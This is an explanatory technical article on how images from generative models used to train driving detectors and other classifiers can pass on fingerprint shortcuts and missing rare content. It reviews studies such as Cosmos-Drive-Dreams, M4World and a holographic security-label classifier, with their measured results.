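# Generator artifacts and inherited blind spots in models trained on synthetic data

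## How generated data reaches a vehicle's or robot's perception system

A self-driving car or mobile robot uses neural networks trained on labelled recordings to identify what surrounds it. The most common kind is a detector, which takes camera images or laser scans and returns a list of objects, each with a category and a box around its position. Another kind, called a policy, returns an action, such as a path for a car or a movement for a robot arm. Both need a lot of training data, and test fleets rarely record the situations that matter most, such as a child stepping out between parked cars in fog.

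Developers now fill part of that gap with generated data: images, video or laser scans sampled from a learned generative model (the generator). In a hand-built simulator, by contrast, artists model each car and programmers write the lighting code. The detector or policy trained on generated data is called the downstream model, and it can inherit the generator's errors.

### From driving logs to labelled video

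Generated driving data starts with recorded driving logs, most of which are uneventful. *HelloWorld* (2026), a driving generator with two billion parameters, drew on a pool of about 1.9 million 40-second clips from a vehicle fleet. In that pool, 82.8% of clips were tagged "straight road" and 69.9% "daytime", while rain appeared in 3.7%. The team kept every clip with a rare tag (tunnels, roundabouts, hard braking, animals) and discarded common ones until 497,773 remained, which raised the share of rain to 13.9%. This kind of balancing changes the proportions of scenes but cannot add one that the fleet never recorded. The team also dropped 53,441 clips for poor image quality, such as fog on the lens or glare. That is sensible if the aim is clean video, but a car's camera also has to cope with glare from a low sun.

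Developers usually adapt a world foundation model to driving or manipulation rather than train a generator on logs alone. A world foundation model is a large generative model of how scenes look and change, pretrained on broad video. HelloWorld is based on one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, and fleet footage made up only 35.1% of the video in its first training stage. The rest included walking tours, indoor scans and computer games.

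The developer next conditions the generator by giving it extra inputs that fix part of the result. For driving, these are typically a text prompt, the camera's path, a detailed road map and a set of three-dimensional boxes marking where vehicles and people should be. Software projects the map and boxes into the camera's view, frame by frame, and the generator produces realistic video based on that projection. Because the developer chose the boxes, the labels already exist and nobody has to annotate the video by hand, which is much of the economic appeal.

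However, the labels are correct only where the generator has drawn the requested object. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this for *M4World*, a driving generator from the Chinese company Meituan. They cut out the image region at each requested box and had a vision-language model judge whether it held an object of the right category. The model found one in 90.6% of regions in M4World's video and 82.6% in video from an older generator, MagicDriveV2. It found one in 95.4% of regions in real footage, so about one M4World label in twenty seems to mark nothing recognisable, beyond the judge's own mistakes. The researchers counted only regions at least 100 pixels across, which excluded small, distant objects.

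The developer then mixes generated clips with real ones and trains the downstream model on them. Before deciding whether to release the model, the developer tests it on held-back recordings, in simulation and eventually on the road. Some developers now also test policies inside a learned world model. The most informative check of the generated data is a synthetic-to-real test, in which developers train the downstream model only on generated data and measure its accuracy only on real data.

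*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports such a test for one real region, which the researchers rebuilt in a simulator and turned back into realistic images. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. A detector named DETR3D scored 45.50 on real images of the region when trained on generated data alone, compared with 48.83 when trained on real images from the same region and 39.98 when trained on real images from elsewhere. A second detector, PETR, did slightly worse with generated data (49.07) than with real images from elsewhere (50.59). Both detectors did best when trained on the generated data combined with those real images from elsewhere. When the generated set left out the target region, generated-only training dropped to 29.39 for DETR3D and 34.41 for PETR. That set was also smaller,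 which accounts for some of the drop, but the content of the images evidently mattered a good deal, in addition to their realism.

### Cosmos-Drive-Dreams and the case for generated data

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, gives the fullest public account of the whole path. The researchers started with Cosmos-1, a world foundation model trained on tens of millions of video clips, and adapted it with about 20,000 hours of driving footage from six cameras. They used a further 750 hours, which came with maps, object boxes and laser scans, to teach the model to follow a drawn layout.

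One pipeline for making training data first renders the map and bounding boxes of a recorded drive as a plain video. A language model then rewrites the drive's caption for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. It may change only the weather, light and time of day, while the road and traffic stay as recorded. In one of the paper's examples, a street lined with palm trees keeps them under snow. The generator produces a front-camera video for each condition, and another model extends it to the remaining cameras. A vision-language model checks the clips for visible faults, such as vanishing objects or distorted shapes, and discards about 3% of them.

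Ren and colleagues tested the effect on real clips, so the gains below are not an artefact of testing on generated images. The table gives results for training sets with 2,000 real clips. The lane detector's F1 score balances missed lanes against false ones. The object detector's score is a form of average precision for detecting vehicles, with some tolerance for error in distance. Both scores run from 0 to 1. "Filtered" means real clips with rain, fog or darkness added by Albumentations, an ordinary image-editing library.

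| Real test clips | Lanes: real only | Lanes: real + filtered | Lanes: real + generated | Vehicles: real only | Vehicles: real + generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 | 0.299 | 0.337 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.323 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.308 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.285 | 0.321 |

The paper's headline gains for lanes, 10.4% in rain and 9.4% in fog, are relative to the real-only score and amount to about five points on a 100-point scale. Simple pixel effects, shown in the filtered column, produced about half of the improvement in rain and fog. The filtered runs are a useful control because they had the same number of extra clips as the generated runs. Adding clips also lengthens training, and *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found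 that earlier generators lost their advantage once the real-only baseline trained equally long. With the number of extra clips matched, the remaining half of the improvement does appear to come from the generator.

The benefit shrinks as real data accumulate. With 20,000 real clips, the lane detector's gain in fog fell to 2.4%, although the vehicle detector's overall score still rose from 0.459 to 0.489. Adding more generated data sometimes lowered scores. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of driving recordings, the vehicle detector's score on a stricter measure that also weighs distance errors rose from 0.446 with real data alone to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers of each. The six-camera detector followed the same pattern. For a laser-scan detector trained with 1,000 real clips, adding generated data raised the score for buses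 from 0.155 to 0.181 but slightly lowered the score for cars, from 0.371 to 0.366.

Ren and colleagues tested driving policies by measuring how far the predicted path strayed from the one actually driven over the next five seconds. With 135,000 real clips, adding three generated clips for each real one reduced the average error from 1.026 to 0.976. In a more targeted test, they added generated clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns, which made up no more than 2% of the training set. The error fell from 0.774 to 0.692 around pedestrians and cyclists and from 1.269 to 1.186 on left turns, while the overall error barely changed (0.920 to 0.923).

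Developers have good reason to use generated data. Waiting for rain and fog is expensive, and a generator pretrained on huge amounts of video can produce passable versions of both. But changing the weather in footage of a real street is easier than generating rare events. The same researchers concede that generators often struggle with events that are rare in their own training data.

In the newest comparable driving result, *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to target the detector's failures automatically. In each round, they pick the 75 validation scenes on which the detector does worst and retrieve similar scenes from the training set. An agent built on a GPT-6 model edits these scenes by inserting objects or changing the weather. A video generator then turns the edited frames into labelled clips, and they retrain the detector. On nuScenes, a public benchmark, the detector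 reached an mAP of 45.98. That is 4.09 points above a baseline that replays the dataset's existing scenes through the generator, and it took about half as many generated frames as the baseline.

Yao and colleagues use the same 150 scenes, the nuScenes validation set, both to choose the targets and to compute the final score. They edit only training scenes, so no test image enters training directly. But each round steers the generated data towards half of the test, and the agent uses the results to advise itself for the next round. The gain on roads outside those 150 scenes is probably smaller.

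### Added traces and missing content

A generator can harm a downstream model by leaving a generator fingerprint in its images, a statistical trace that real images lack. The trace is often in texture or very fine detail, and people may not notice it. It becomes dangerous when it correlates with a label, because the downstream model can then use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the real world.

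Object insertion could easily make a generator's artifacts line up with the labels. In DriveDreamer-RSI, an image-editing model repaints a patch of the frame to add an object such as a cyclist, and software fits the new label tightly around it. If repainting leaves a trace, the trace sits exactly where the label does, and a detector could reduce its training error by responding to the trace instead of the cyclist. Nobody has shown this happening in that system, and the video generator redraws the whole scene afterwards, which may blur the difference between the patch and its surroundings.

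The closest measured example on driving data involves inserted objects whose style does not match the scene. Zeng and colleagues placed 3D models of vehicles and other objects into nuScenes scenes, used a generator to blend them in, and trained a detector on the result. The detector reached an mAP of 39.8 with objects from Trellis, a general-purpose 3D generator, and 40.7 with objects modelled on things cut out of the driving footage. The researchers attribute the difference to the Trellis style, which does not quite fit driving scenes and leaves artifacts after insertion. Shape may also have played a part, because the experiment changed the whole source of objects. The difference was modest, since even the Trellis version beat training on real data alone (36.1).

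The opposite fault is missing content. An inherited gap is a kind of person, place, object or outcome that the generator draws rarely or wrongly, so the downstream model handles it badly. Cheng and colleagues give the example of trucks that haul whole trees. From behind, branches hide nearly all of the truck, and hundreds of thousands of hours of logs contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. Ordinary training did not make their generator reliable on such rare objects, so they had to adapt it separately for each case with a short extra round of training. Half the examples in that round came from the few real clips and half from normal driving.

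A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only one of the 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks in a test set (1.0%). Adding 500 clips generated after the repair raised that to 69 boxes (69.7%). Because the trucks are so rare, the boxes probably show only a handful of vehicles, so the exact figure means little. It matters more that the generated data helped only after someone had noticed the gap, found real examples and trained the generator on them.

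Density and coverage are two measures of how well generated data match real data. Density measures how tightly generated samples cluster around real ones, and coverage is the share of real samples that have a generated sample nearby. A generator that produces only flawless images of midday motorways scores high on density and low on coverage. Rare things affect coverage only in proportion to how often they occur in the real sample, so a generator could omit every truck hauling trees and its coverage score would hardly change.

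Validation on generated images catches neither fault. Suppose a developer holds back a tenth of the generated clips as a test set. These clips carry the same fingerprint as the training clips, so a detector that relies on it still scores well. They also lack the same objects, so the test can't show that the detector misses them. Even with real test data, an average score can hide the gap. Cheng and colleagues' detector scored 66.7% mAP on their regular test set while missing 98 of the 99 tree-truck boxes, and it scored 66.8% after the repair. Automatic filters don't solve this either. A fault checker such as the one in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams looks for clips with visible errors, but a faint texture common to every clip doesn't stand out, and a truck that the generator never drew leaves no clip to reject.

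*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that without filtering and closed-loop checks (tests in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next), synthetic data can introduce artifacts, bias planners or make a model's confidence less trustworthy. It adds that the field still has no standard way to measure how well such data cover rare events.

### How far the evidence reaches

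Much of the controlled evidence on generator artifacts and inherited blind spots comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Researchers can train dozens of them cheaply, changing only the generator. Doing the same with a full driving system would cost far more, and few people outside the companies that build such systems have access to one.

The driving results above come from research models tested on recordings of real driving. NVIDIA's policy used a single front camera, had no route to follow and never controlled a car. It was scored by comparing its predicted paths with recorded ones. None of these experiments tested a deployed driving system or a robot arm, although generated data reaches robots through the same steps. Detectors and policies learn from images by much the same methods as classifiers, so it is reasonable to expect the same weaknesses in them,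 though it is harder to guess how severe they are. A vehicle that combines several cameras with laser scans may depend less on any one image cue, unless the same generator also produced the laser scans used in training.

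## A label inspector that learned to recognise the image generator

Security labels are holographic stickers that let a customer check with a phone whether a product is genuine. When someone peels off a label made by the company Authentic Vision, a diagonal grid called the VOID pattern appears, and the product no longer counts as genuine. A neural network checks phone scans for that pattern. Each new label shape requires new annotated scans, so the company, like a car developer, has a reason to want generated images. In *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024) trained networks on such images, and some of those networks mostly distinguished generated images from real photographs.

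The researchers had 289,309 scans of 43,517 labels. They set aside about a tenth of the labels for testing, which gave 26,990 genuine test scans and 2,448 counterfeit ones (scans that show the VOID pattern). The other 240,075 genuine and 19,796 counterfeit scans were available for training.

The researchers used two generators, BicycleGAN and Palette. BicycleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Palette is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Both turn a factory photograph of a label into a plausible phone scan, with reflections and blur. The researchers trained a separate copy of each generator for each class and made 50,000 images per class. They then trained a standard image classifier, EfficientNet-B0, five times on each mix of data and tested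 it only on real scans.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. A classifier that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. The table shows results for images cropped to the hologram.

| Genuine training images | Counterfeit training images | Real genuine scans correct | Real counterfeit scans correct | Balanced accuracy, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
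| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |

### Genuine labels judged counterfeit

When trained with BicycleGAN images as the genuine class and real scans as the counterfeit class, the classifier rejected 88% of real genuine labels, or nearly 24,000 scans. On uncropped images it rejected almost all of them, and balanced accuracy fell to 50%. The 98% score on counterfeits means little, because the classifier called almost everything counterfeit. Every real scan in its training data was a counterfeit, and the test set contained only real scans.

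Poor image quality alone can't explain this. When the researchers kept BicycleGAN's genuine images but replaced the real counterfeits with generated ones, accuracy on genuine labels rose from 12% to 99%. Replacing real images with worse ones should not help unless the classifier had been using the difference between real and generated images to tell the classes apart. With both classes generated, the source no longer separated them so easily, and the classifier had to look for the VOID pattern. It still missed more counterfeits than the classifier trained on real scans, so generated data has a drawback even when all classes come from the same kind of generator.

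More realistic images helped only somewhat. Palette's genuine images were statistically closer to real scans than BicycleGAN's, with a Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure; lower is better) of 11.64 against 22.65. The classifier trained on Palette's images still rejected about half of the genuine labels.

The exact share of genuine labels that the classifier accepted is uncertain, because the printed figures for Palette are inconsistent. The mean of 0.42 and 0.96 is 0.69, but the paper gives 0.76. The spreads between training runs are also wrong, since spreads of 0.00 and 0.01 for the two classes can't produce a spread of 0.05 for their mean. If 0.76 and 0.96 are right, the classifier accepted 56% of genuine labels instead of 42%, which is still too few for a usable product.

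Wimmer and colleagues infer the shortcut from this pattern of errors. They could have tested for it more directly by showing the mixed-data classifier some generated counterfeits and seeing whether it called them genuine. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the generator network from that of the processing around it. BicycleGAN worked from greyscale factory photographs at a larger size, and the researchers then shrank its output, which can leave its own trace. A developer's pipeline usually includes similar steps, so the practical danger is much the same.

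### How upsampling leaves a fingerprint

Wimmer and colleagues made the fingerprints visible with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to pixel-by-pixel alternation. They averaged the logarithm of each wave's strength over 5,000 generated images and subtracted the same average for 5,000 real ones. A perfect generator would give values near zero everywhere. BicycleGAN gave a regular grid of peaks, which the researchers attribute mainly to upsampling.

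Many generators first produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in several steps. A common method inserts zeros between the values and fills them in with a learned filter. In one dimension, let x be the original row and y the row with a zero after each value. Write X(f) and Y(f) for their spectra, where f is the frequency in cycles per sample. The zeros contribute nothing to the sum, and each remaining value sits at twice its old position, so

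Y(f) = X(2f).

The spectrum of any sampled signal repeats at intervals of 1 cycle per sample, so Y's spectrum repeats at intervals of 1/2. Whatever X had at frequency 0 appears in Y at both 0 and 1/2, the fastest alternation pixels can show. The filter has to remove that high-frequency copy.

Zero insertion turns the constant row 1, 1, 1, 1 into a row that begins 1, 0, 1, 0, which is an average of 0.5 plus an alternation of ±0.5. A filter with weights [a, 1, a] adds a times each neighbour to every value, which multiplies the average by 1 + 2a and the alternation by 1 − 2a. With [0.5, 1, 0.5], the second factor is zero and the row returns to all 1s. With [0.4, 1, 0.4], the average becomes 0.9 and an alternation of ±0.1 remains, so the row begins 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8.

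In an image, the same leftover runs in both directions and forms a faint checkerboard. If the generator doubles the size again, it stretches the first checkerboard and may add a finer one, which is why the peaks form a grid. Training adjusts the filters to make images look right, but nothing forces the weights to cancel the copy exactly.

The pattern was hard to remove, even once it was known. Wimmer and colleagues tried two methods that others had developed to fool fake-image detectors. One subtracts the average spectral difference from each generated image, and the other suppresses the peaks. When BicycleGAN generated the genuine class and the counterfeits were real, the first method raised balanced accuracy only from 56% to 62%, and the second lowered it to 51%. Neither changed the fingerprints much. The paper prints identical post-treatment results for Palette with real counterfeits,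 probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear whether either method helped there.

### What diffusion models and their decoders leave

Diffusion models also leave periodic traces in their images. In *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) subtracted a denoised copy from each of 1,000 images per generator and averaged the results, which mostly cancelled out the pictured content. They found clear spectral peaks for GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and much weaker ones for ADM and DALL·E 2.

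Part of the trace comes from the autoencoder, a component that plays no part in removing noise. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image to save computation. The autoencoder's encoder compresses images into this form, and its decoder expands the finished result back into pixels. Many video generators work this way too.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, isolated the effect of the autoencoder in inpainting, where a generator repaints only a marked part of a photograph. They passed real photographs through the autoencoder without generating any new content. A widely used detector of generated images called 91% of these photographs fake, compared with 1% of the untouched originals. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced about 97% of the change that inpainting causes in the spectrum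 of the unedited background. They included 12,041 sets of images from Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes, so the effect isn't limited to portraits or product shots.

Their explanation is that compression discards fine random detail, such as the noise of the camera sensor. The decoder can't know what that noise was, and its best guess in terms of squared error is the average of all images that fit the compressed version. Averages are smoother than individual images. If x is the image and z its compressed form, the law of total variance says

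Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The decoder's output keeps roughly the first term and loses the second, which is mostly fine noise. Real autoencoders use more complicated training objectives, but Nebioglu and colleagues still measured this loss of noise in Stable Diffusion and extended the analysis to the newer SDXL and FLUX.1. A developer therefore can't assume that clean-looking output is free of traces, since the trace may be a lack of sensor noise that a human inspector wouldn't notice.

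Newer generators haven't solved the problem for downstream classifiers either. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) reports a larger version of the security-label failure. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, adding ten categories at a time. At each stage, the classifier trained on real images of the new categories and generated images of all the old ones. Its average accuracy on real images was only 33.27%. It did well when choosing only among the categories of a single stage, but when choosing among all of them, it tended to put real photographs of old categories into the newest group, the only group for which it had just seen real images.

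The choice of generator made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 33.27% with images from Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, and 32.65% with images from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using one generator for half of the old categories and the other for the rest raised accuracy to about 39%, which is still poor.

The researchers then generated images for the new categories too, so that they had real and generated examples of the same things. For each category, they compared the classifier's internal features for real images with the average features for generated ones and found the main direction in which the two differed. They combined these directions across categories and removed 80% of each feature's component along the five strongest. With a further training term that pulled generated features towards real ones, accuracy rose to 69.73%. The old categories had contained usable information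 that the trace had obscured. Fully removing the directions lowered accuracy to 56.92%, which suggests that the trace and the content overlap in the classifier's features.

### How well traces carry over between generators

Researchers have long hoped for one detector that catches fake images from every generator, and in 2019 that looked feasible. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a standard classifier to separate real photographs from the output of a single GAN, ProGAN. They used 720,000 images, half of them real, and blurred or compressed many at random during training. They then tested the classifier on ten other image generators and processing methods. On a scale where chance is 50 and perfect ranking is 100, it scored 98.5 on StyleGAN, 88.2 on BigGAN and 96.8 on CycleGAN, but only 63.9 on a method for sharpening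 images and 66.3 on face swaps.

All of these systems repeatedly enlarged small grids, so they could plausibly leave common traces. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) gives some support for this. It found that a classifier using the frequency spectrum generalised between kinds of picture, such as from horses to other subjects, much better than one using the pixels. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) found that even separately trained copies of one generator can share traces.

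Wang and colleagues were right to include "for now" in their title. Corvi and colleagues tested the same detector on diffusion models and measured 50.9% accuracy on Stable Diffusion and 50.3% on DALL·E 2, where guessing gives 50%. A stronger detector trained on ProGAN reached 62.1% on Stable Diffusion. It usually scored generated images higher than real ones, so much of its error came from the cut-off score. When Corvi and colleagues trained that detector on Latent Diffusion images instead, it reached 99.7% on the closely related Stable Diffusion but only 50.4% on DALL·E 2, which is also a diffusion model.

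Recent detectors do better when the familiar traces are present. Nebioglu and colleagues found that one, DDA, was 97.6% accurate on standard inpainted images from three latent diffusion systems. When they restored the original pixels outside the repainted area, which kept the fake object but removed the decoder's trace from the background, accuracy fell to 58.4%. Their best detector trained partly on such restored images reached 69.4% on familiar generators and 58.6% on an unfamiliar one. So the 2019 result holds today mainly among generators with similar components, and a detector that works on one family may fail on another. Neither Corvi nor Nebioglu and colleagues tested the video generators now used for driving data.

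That failure offers little reassurance to someone training a vehicle detector, because the detector can rely on a shortcut that doesn't transfer. It only has to distinguish the output of its own training generator from real footage, which is much easier. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on standard inpainted images and tested them on more images of the same kind, accuracy was 95% to 98%.

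### When a rare object exists only in generated frames

Suppose a developer has no real footage of wheelchair users on a motorway and generates 5,000 frames of them, while every other training frame is real. The generator's fingerprint then appears in exactly the frames labelled "wheelchair user". A whole-image classifier could learn the fingerprint instead of the wheelchair. On the road it would miss real wheelchair users, because real camera frames don't carry the fingerprint.

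An object detector has a harder task, because it must also draw a box in the right place. If the whole frame is generated, the trace covers everything and can't help the detector locate the wheelchair, though it could still influence which category the detector chooses. With inpainted objects, as in DriveDreamer-RSI, the trace can also reveal the position, especially if software restores the original pixels around the object. Nebioglu and colleagues showed one fake-image detector only the repainted areas, and it still reached about 75% accuracy, so some trace evidently remains in the object itself.

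Developers already build training sets this way. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025), for example, describes a collision-avoidance system for automated aircraft trained on images of real skies with generated planes and helicopters added. Generated images are useful here because real close encounters are rare and dangerous to stage.

Generated frames can create a shortcut even when the object also appears in real ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000 real frames of foggy roads, 100 of which contain a pedestrian, and 800 generated foggy frames that all contain one. Half of the foggy frames contain a pedestrian, so the set is balanced overall, but only a tenth of the real ones do. A model that can distinguish real frames from generated ones can still learn that real fog usually means no pedestrian.

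Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that this problem is general. If a label is associated with a condition such as fog in the real data, adding generated images cannot make the label independent of condition and source together, because the proportions among the real images stay the same. They therefore trained first on balanced generated images and then on real images alone, so that no stage mixed the two sources. On one set of face photographs with a strong built-in bias, this beat two ways of mixing the sources by more than ten points, with the same number of generated images. The experiments covered faces and animals, not roads.

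Cut-and-paste images give some idea of how a detector might react to inserted objects. According to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025), most leading methods for finding unexpected objects on the road train on objects cut from other photographs and pasted into street scenes. *ClimaOoD* (2025) notes that these objects often differ from the background in brightness and colour. *DeePaste* (2021) used inpainting to smooth the pasted borders, out of concern that detectors were learning them. With the other blending methods unchanged, this raised the average detection score from 73.9 to 77.8. Generated insertions have smoother borders but a generator's texture inside, so detectors could learn the texture instead.

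De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, come much closer to the driving case. They used Stable Diffusion to add six kinds of animal to Cityscapes street scenes and blended the original pixels back around each one. They then trained networks to assign every pixel to a category. That training included no labelled real animals, but the test used real photographs from a different collection, Pascal.

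The results varied widely between networks. Segmenter scored 92.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions, close to its 94.8 when trained on real Pascal photographs. ConvNeXt scored 65.5 against 94.4, and DeepLabV3+ scored 30.4 against 80.6. A fingerprint shortcut could produce gaps like these, but so could the change from street scenes to Pascal's varied photographs. Even for cars and people it had learned from real street scenes, DeepLabV3+ scored only 42.2 on Pascal, against 85.8.

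De Jorge and colleagues also ran a version that helps separate the two explanations, inpainting familiar categories such as cars and people along with the animals so that a repainted area no longer always contained an animal. The animal score rose slightly for Segmenter, to 93.1, and by more for ConvNeXt, to 69.8, but fell for DeepLabV3+, to 28.1. If the shortcut had been the main cause of the low scores, breaking it should have helped the weaker networks far more. The comparison is imperfect because the training set stayed the same size and so held fewer added animals, but it suggests that the shortcut played a modest part at most.

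None of these experiments isolates the shortcut in a driving object detector, so the risk there is still inferred from classifiers. M4World provides some evidence against the worst case, because Cheng and colleagues' detector learned to find most of the tree-hauling trucks almost entirely from generated clips. We can't tell from this result whether the generator's trace contributed to the misses.

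Nebioglu and colleagues' autoencoder test suggests a simple way to check whether the detector is responding to traces left by the generator. A developer could take real frames that contain no such truck, pass them through the generator's encoder and decoder, and count how often the detector reports one. If false reports become much more common than on the untouched frames, the detector is responding to the traces.

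## Classifiers trained on images from successive text-to-image models

Generating every training image avoids the shortcut that spoiled the security-label classifier, but the images must still represent the real world accurately. Newer generators should do this better because their images look more realistic and follow prompts more closely.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers on each model's images alone and testing them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, newer models generally produced worse training data.

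### Accuracy on real photographs

The experiment used ImageNet, a set of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers chose 200 categories at random, including goldfish and school buses, and generated 500 images per category with each model. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on each model's 100,000 images and tested it on 10,000 real photographs. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

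The table also gives each classifier's accuracy on held-back images from its own generator. Distilled models are faster versions that generate an image in four steps instead of 50.

| Training images | Year | Accuracy on own generator's images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6% | 30.5% |
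| SDXL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 94.6% | 38.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 97.6% | 15.0% |
| Sana | 2024 | 97.3% | 22.1% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Flux-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 94.4% | 16.1% |
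| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both full-size models from 2023, and Lumina 2.0 did better than the older Flux-dev. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, did best, and Qwen-Image, the newest, did worst. Each distilled model also did worse than the model it came from, which matters to anyone generating millions of frames on a limited budget.

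The paper's conclusion mentions fourteen generators, but the paper reports accuracies for only the thirteen above. The fourteenth may be a model labelled "pixelart", which appears among the sample pictures but has no reported accuracy.

Accuracy on a generator's own images was a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. The classifier trained on SDXL-Turbo images scored highest on that generator's images but second to last on real photographs. The high scores on generated images show that the classifiers had learned their training images well, but those images were too easy and too unlike the real photographs in the test.

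The trend also held for three other classifier designs and, in a smaller test with five of the generators, for object detection. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM3, a segmentation model, to draw the boxes in both real and generated images. The detector's average precision on real photographs was 20.2 out of 100 when trained on real images, 11.9 when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 when trained on images from Qwen-Image. The performance of a network that assigns every pixel to a category declined similarly. Both networks started from weights trained on real ImageNet photographs, but this did not prevent the decline.

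Newer generators scored higher on two standard measures of how well an image matches its prompt, but generators with higher scores tended to produce worse training data. The sample images show a pattern that may explain this. Given only an object's name, newer models tend to place the object in the centre, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background. Such an image fits the prompt "broom" well, but real photographs also show brooms half hidden in cluttered corners. The correlation doesn't prove that better prompt-following caused the decline, because the generators also differ in size, design and training data.

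### Structure, texture and fine detail

To find out what was wrong with the images, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time. They applied each change to real and generated images alike, trained new classifiers on each set, and compared the gaps in accuracy on real test images. If removing texture narrows the gap, texture was part of the problem. The classifier trained on real images serves as a control, since losing information lowers its accuracy too.

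For structure, they used Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates how far each point in a picture is from the camera. The depth map keeps shapes and layout but has no colour or surface pattern. For texture, they used BagNet, which classifies images using only patches of 9×9 pixels. Such a patch may show fur or brickwork, but it is too small to show the outline of a dog or a house.

The gap between real and generated training data was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and much larger with small patches. Generated images therefore had fairly good shapes and poor textures. But a depth estimator might correct odd shapes, which would make the structure look better than it is.

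The researchers also filtered the images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad changes in brightness, and a high-pass filter keeps edges and fine grain. The gap was larger for fine detail, which is consistent with the texture result. The paper's text appears to swap the definitions of the two filters, so the exact frequency bands are uncertain.

Some of the damage to fine detail comes from the autoencoder. To measure how much, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real training photographs through three autoencoders without generating new images. With the Flux autoencoder, classifier accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.6% on ordinary images, but from 51.6% to 37.7% on high-pass images. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder gave almost the same results (70.5% and 37.6%), so the difference between the two autoencoders can't explain why Flux-dev's images were so much worse for training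 than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

To improve the prompts, the researchers had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences, covering the foreground, background and visible objects. Using these captions as prompts raised accuracy on real photographs, especially for the newer models, and improved the scores for structure and broad detail. Texture and fine detail hardly improved. A caption can specify a dog in a snowy field, but it contains very little information about how light falls on individual hairs.

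As Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, this is a best case, because a developer who needs generated images usually lacks real ones to describe. The variety of captions also mattered. When the researchers used 100 captions per category and generated five images from each, results worsened most for the models that relied most on captions.

### Realistic images in an unrealistic collection

A set of generated images can be unrealistic even if every image in it looks real. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with the density and coverage metrics, comparing images by their features in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

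Both measures start by drawing a neighbourhood around each real image, reaching as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. For a generated image y, let c(y) be the number of these neighbourhoods that contain it. Then

density = (average of c(y) over all generated images) / k

coverage = share of real neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image.

A generator that matched the real images would have a density of about 1 and a coverage close to 100%. With k = 5 and 100 real images, if every generated image falls where the same ten neighbourhoods overlap, density is 10/5 = 2 but coverage is only 10%.

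With class-name prompts, many of the generators that made poor training data showed this pattern of high density and low coverage. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests that their images had moved away from real photographs altogether. Accuracy was generally higher where coverage was higher and density lower. Detailed captions raised coverage and reduced density, so the generators could produce more varied scenes than they did from class names alone.

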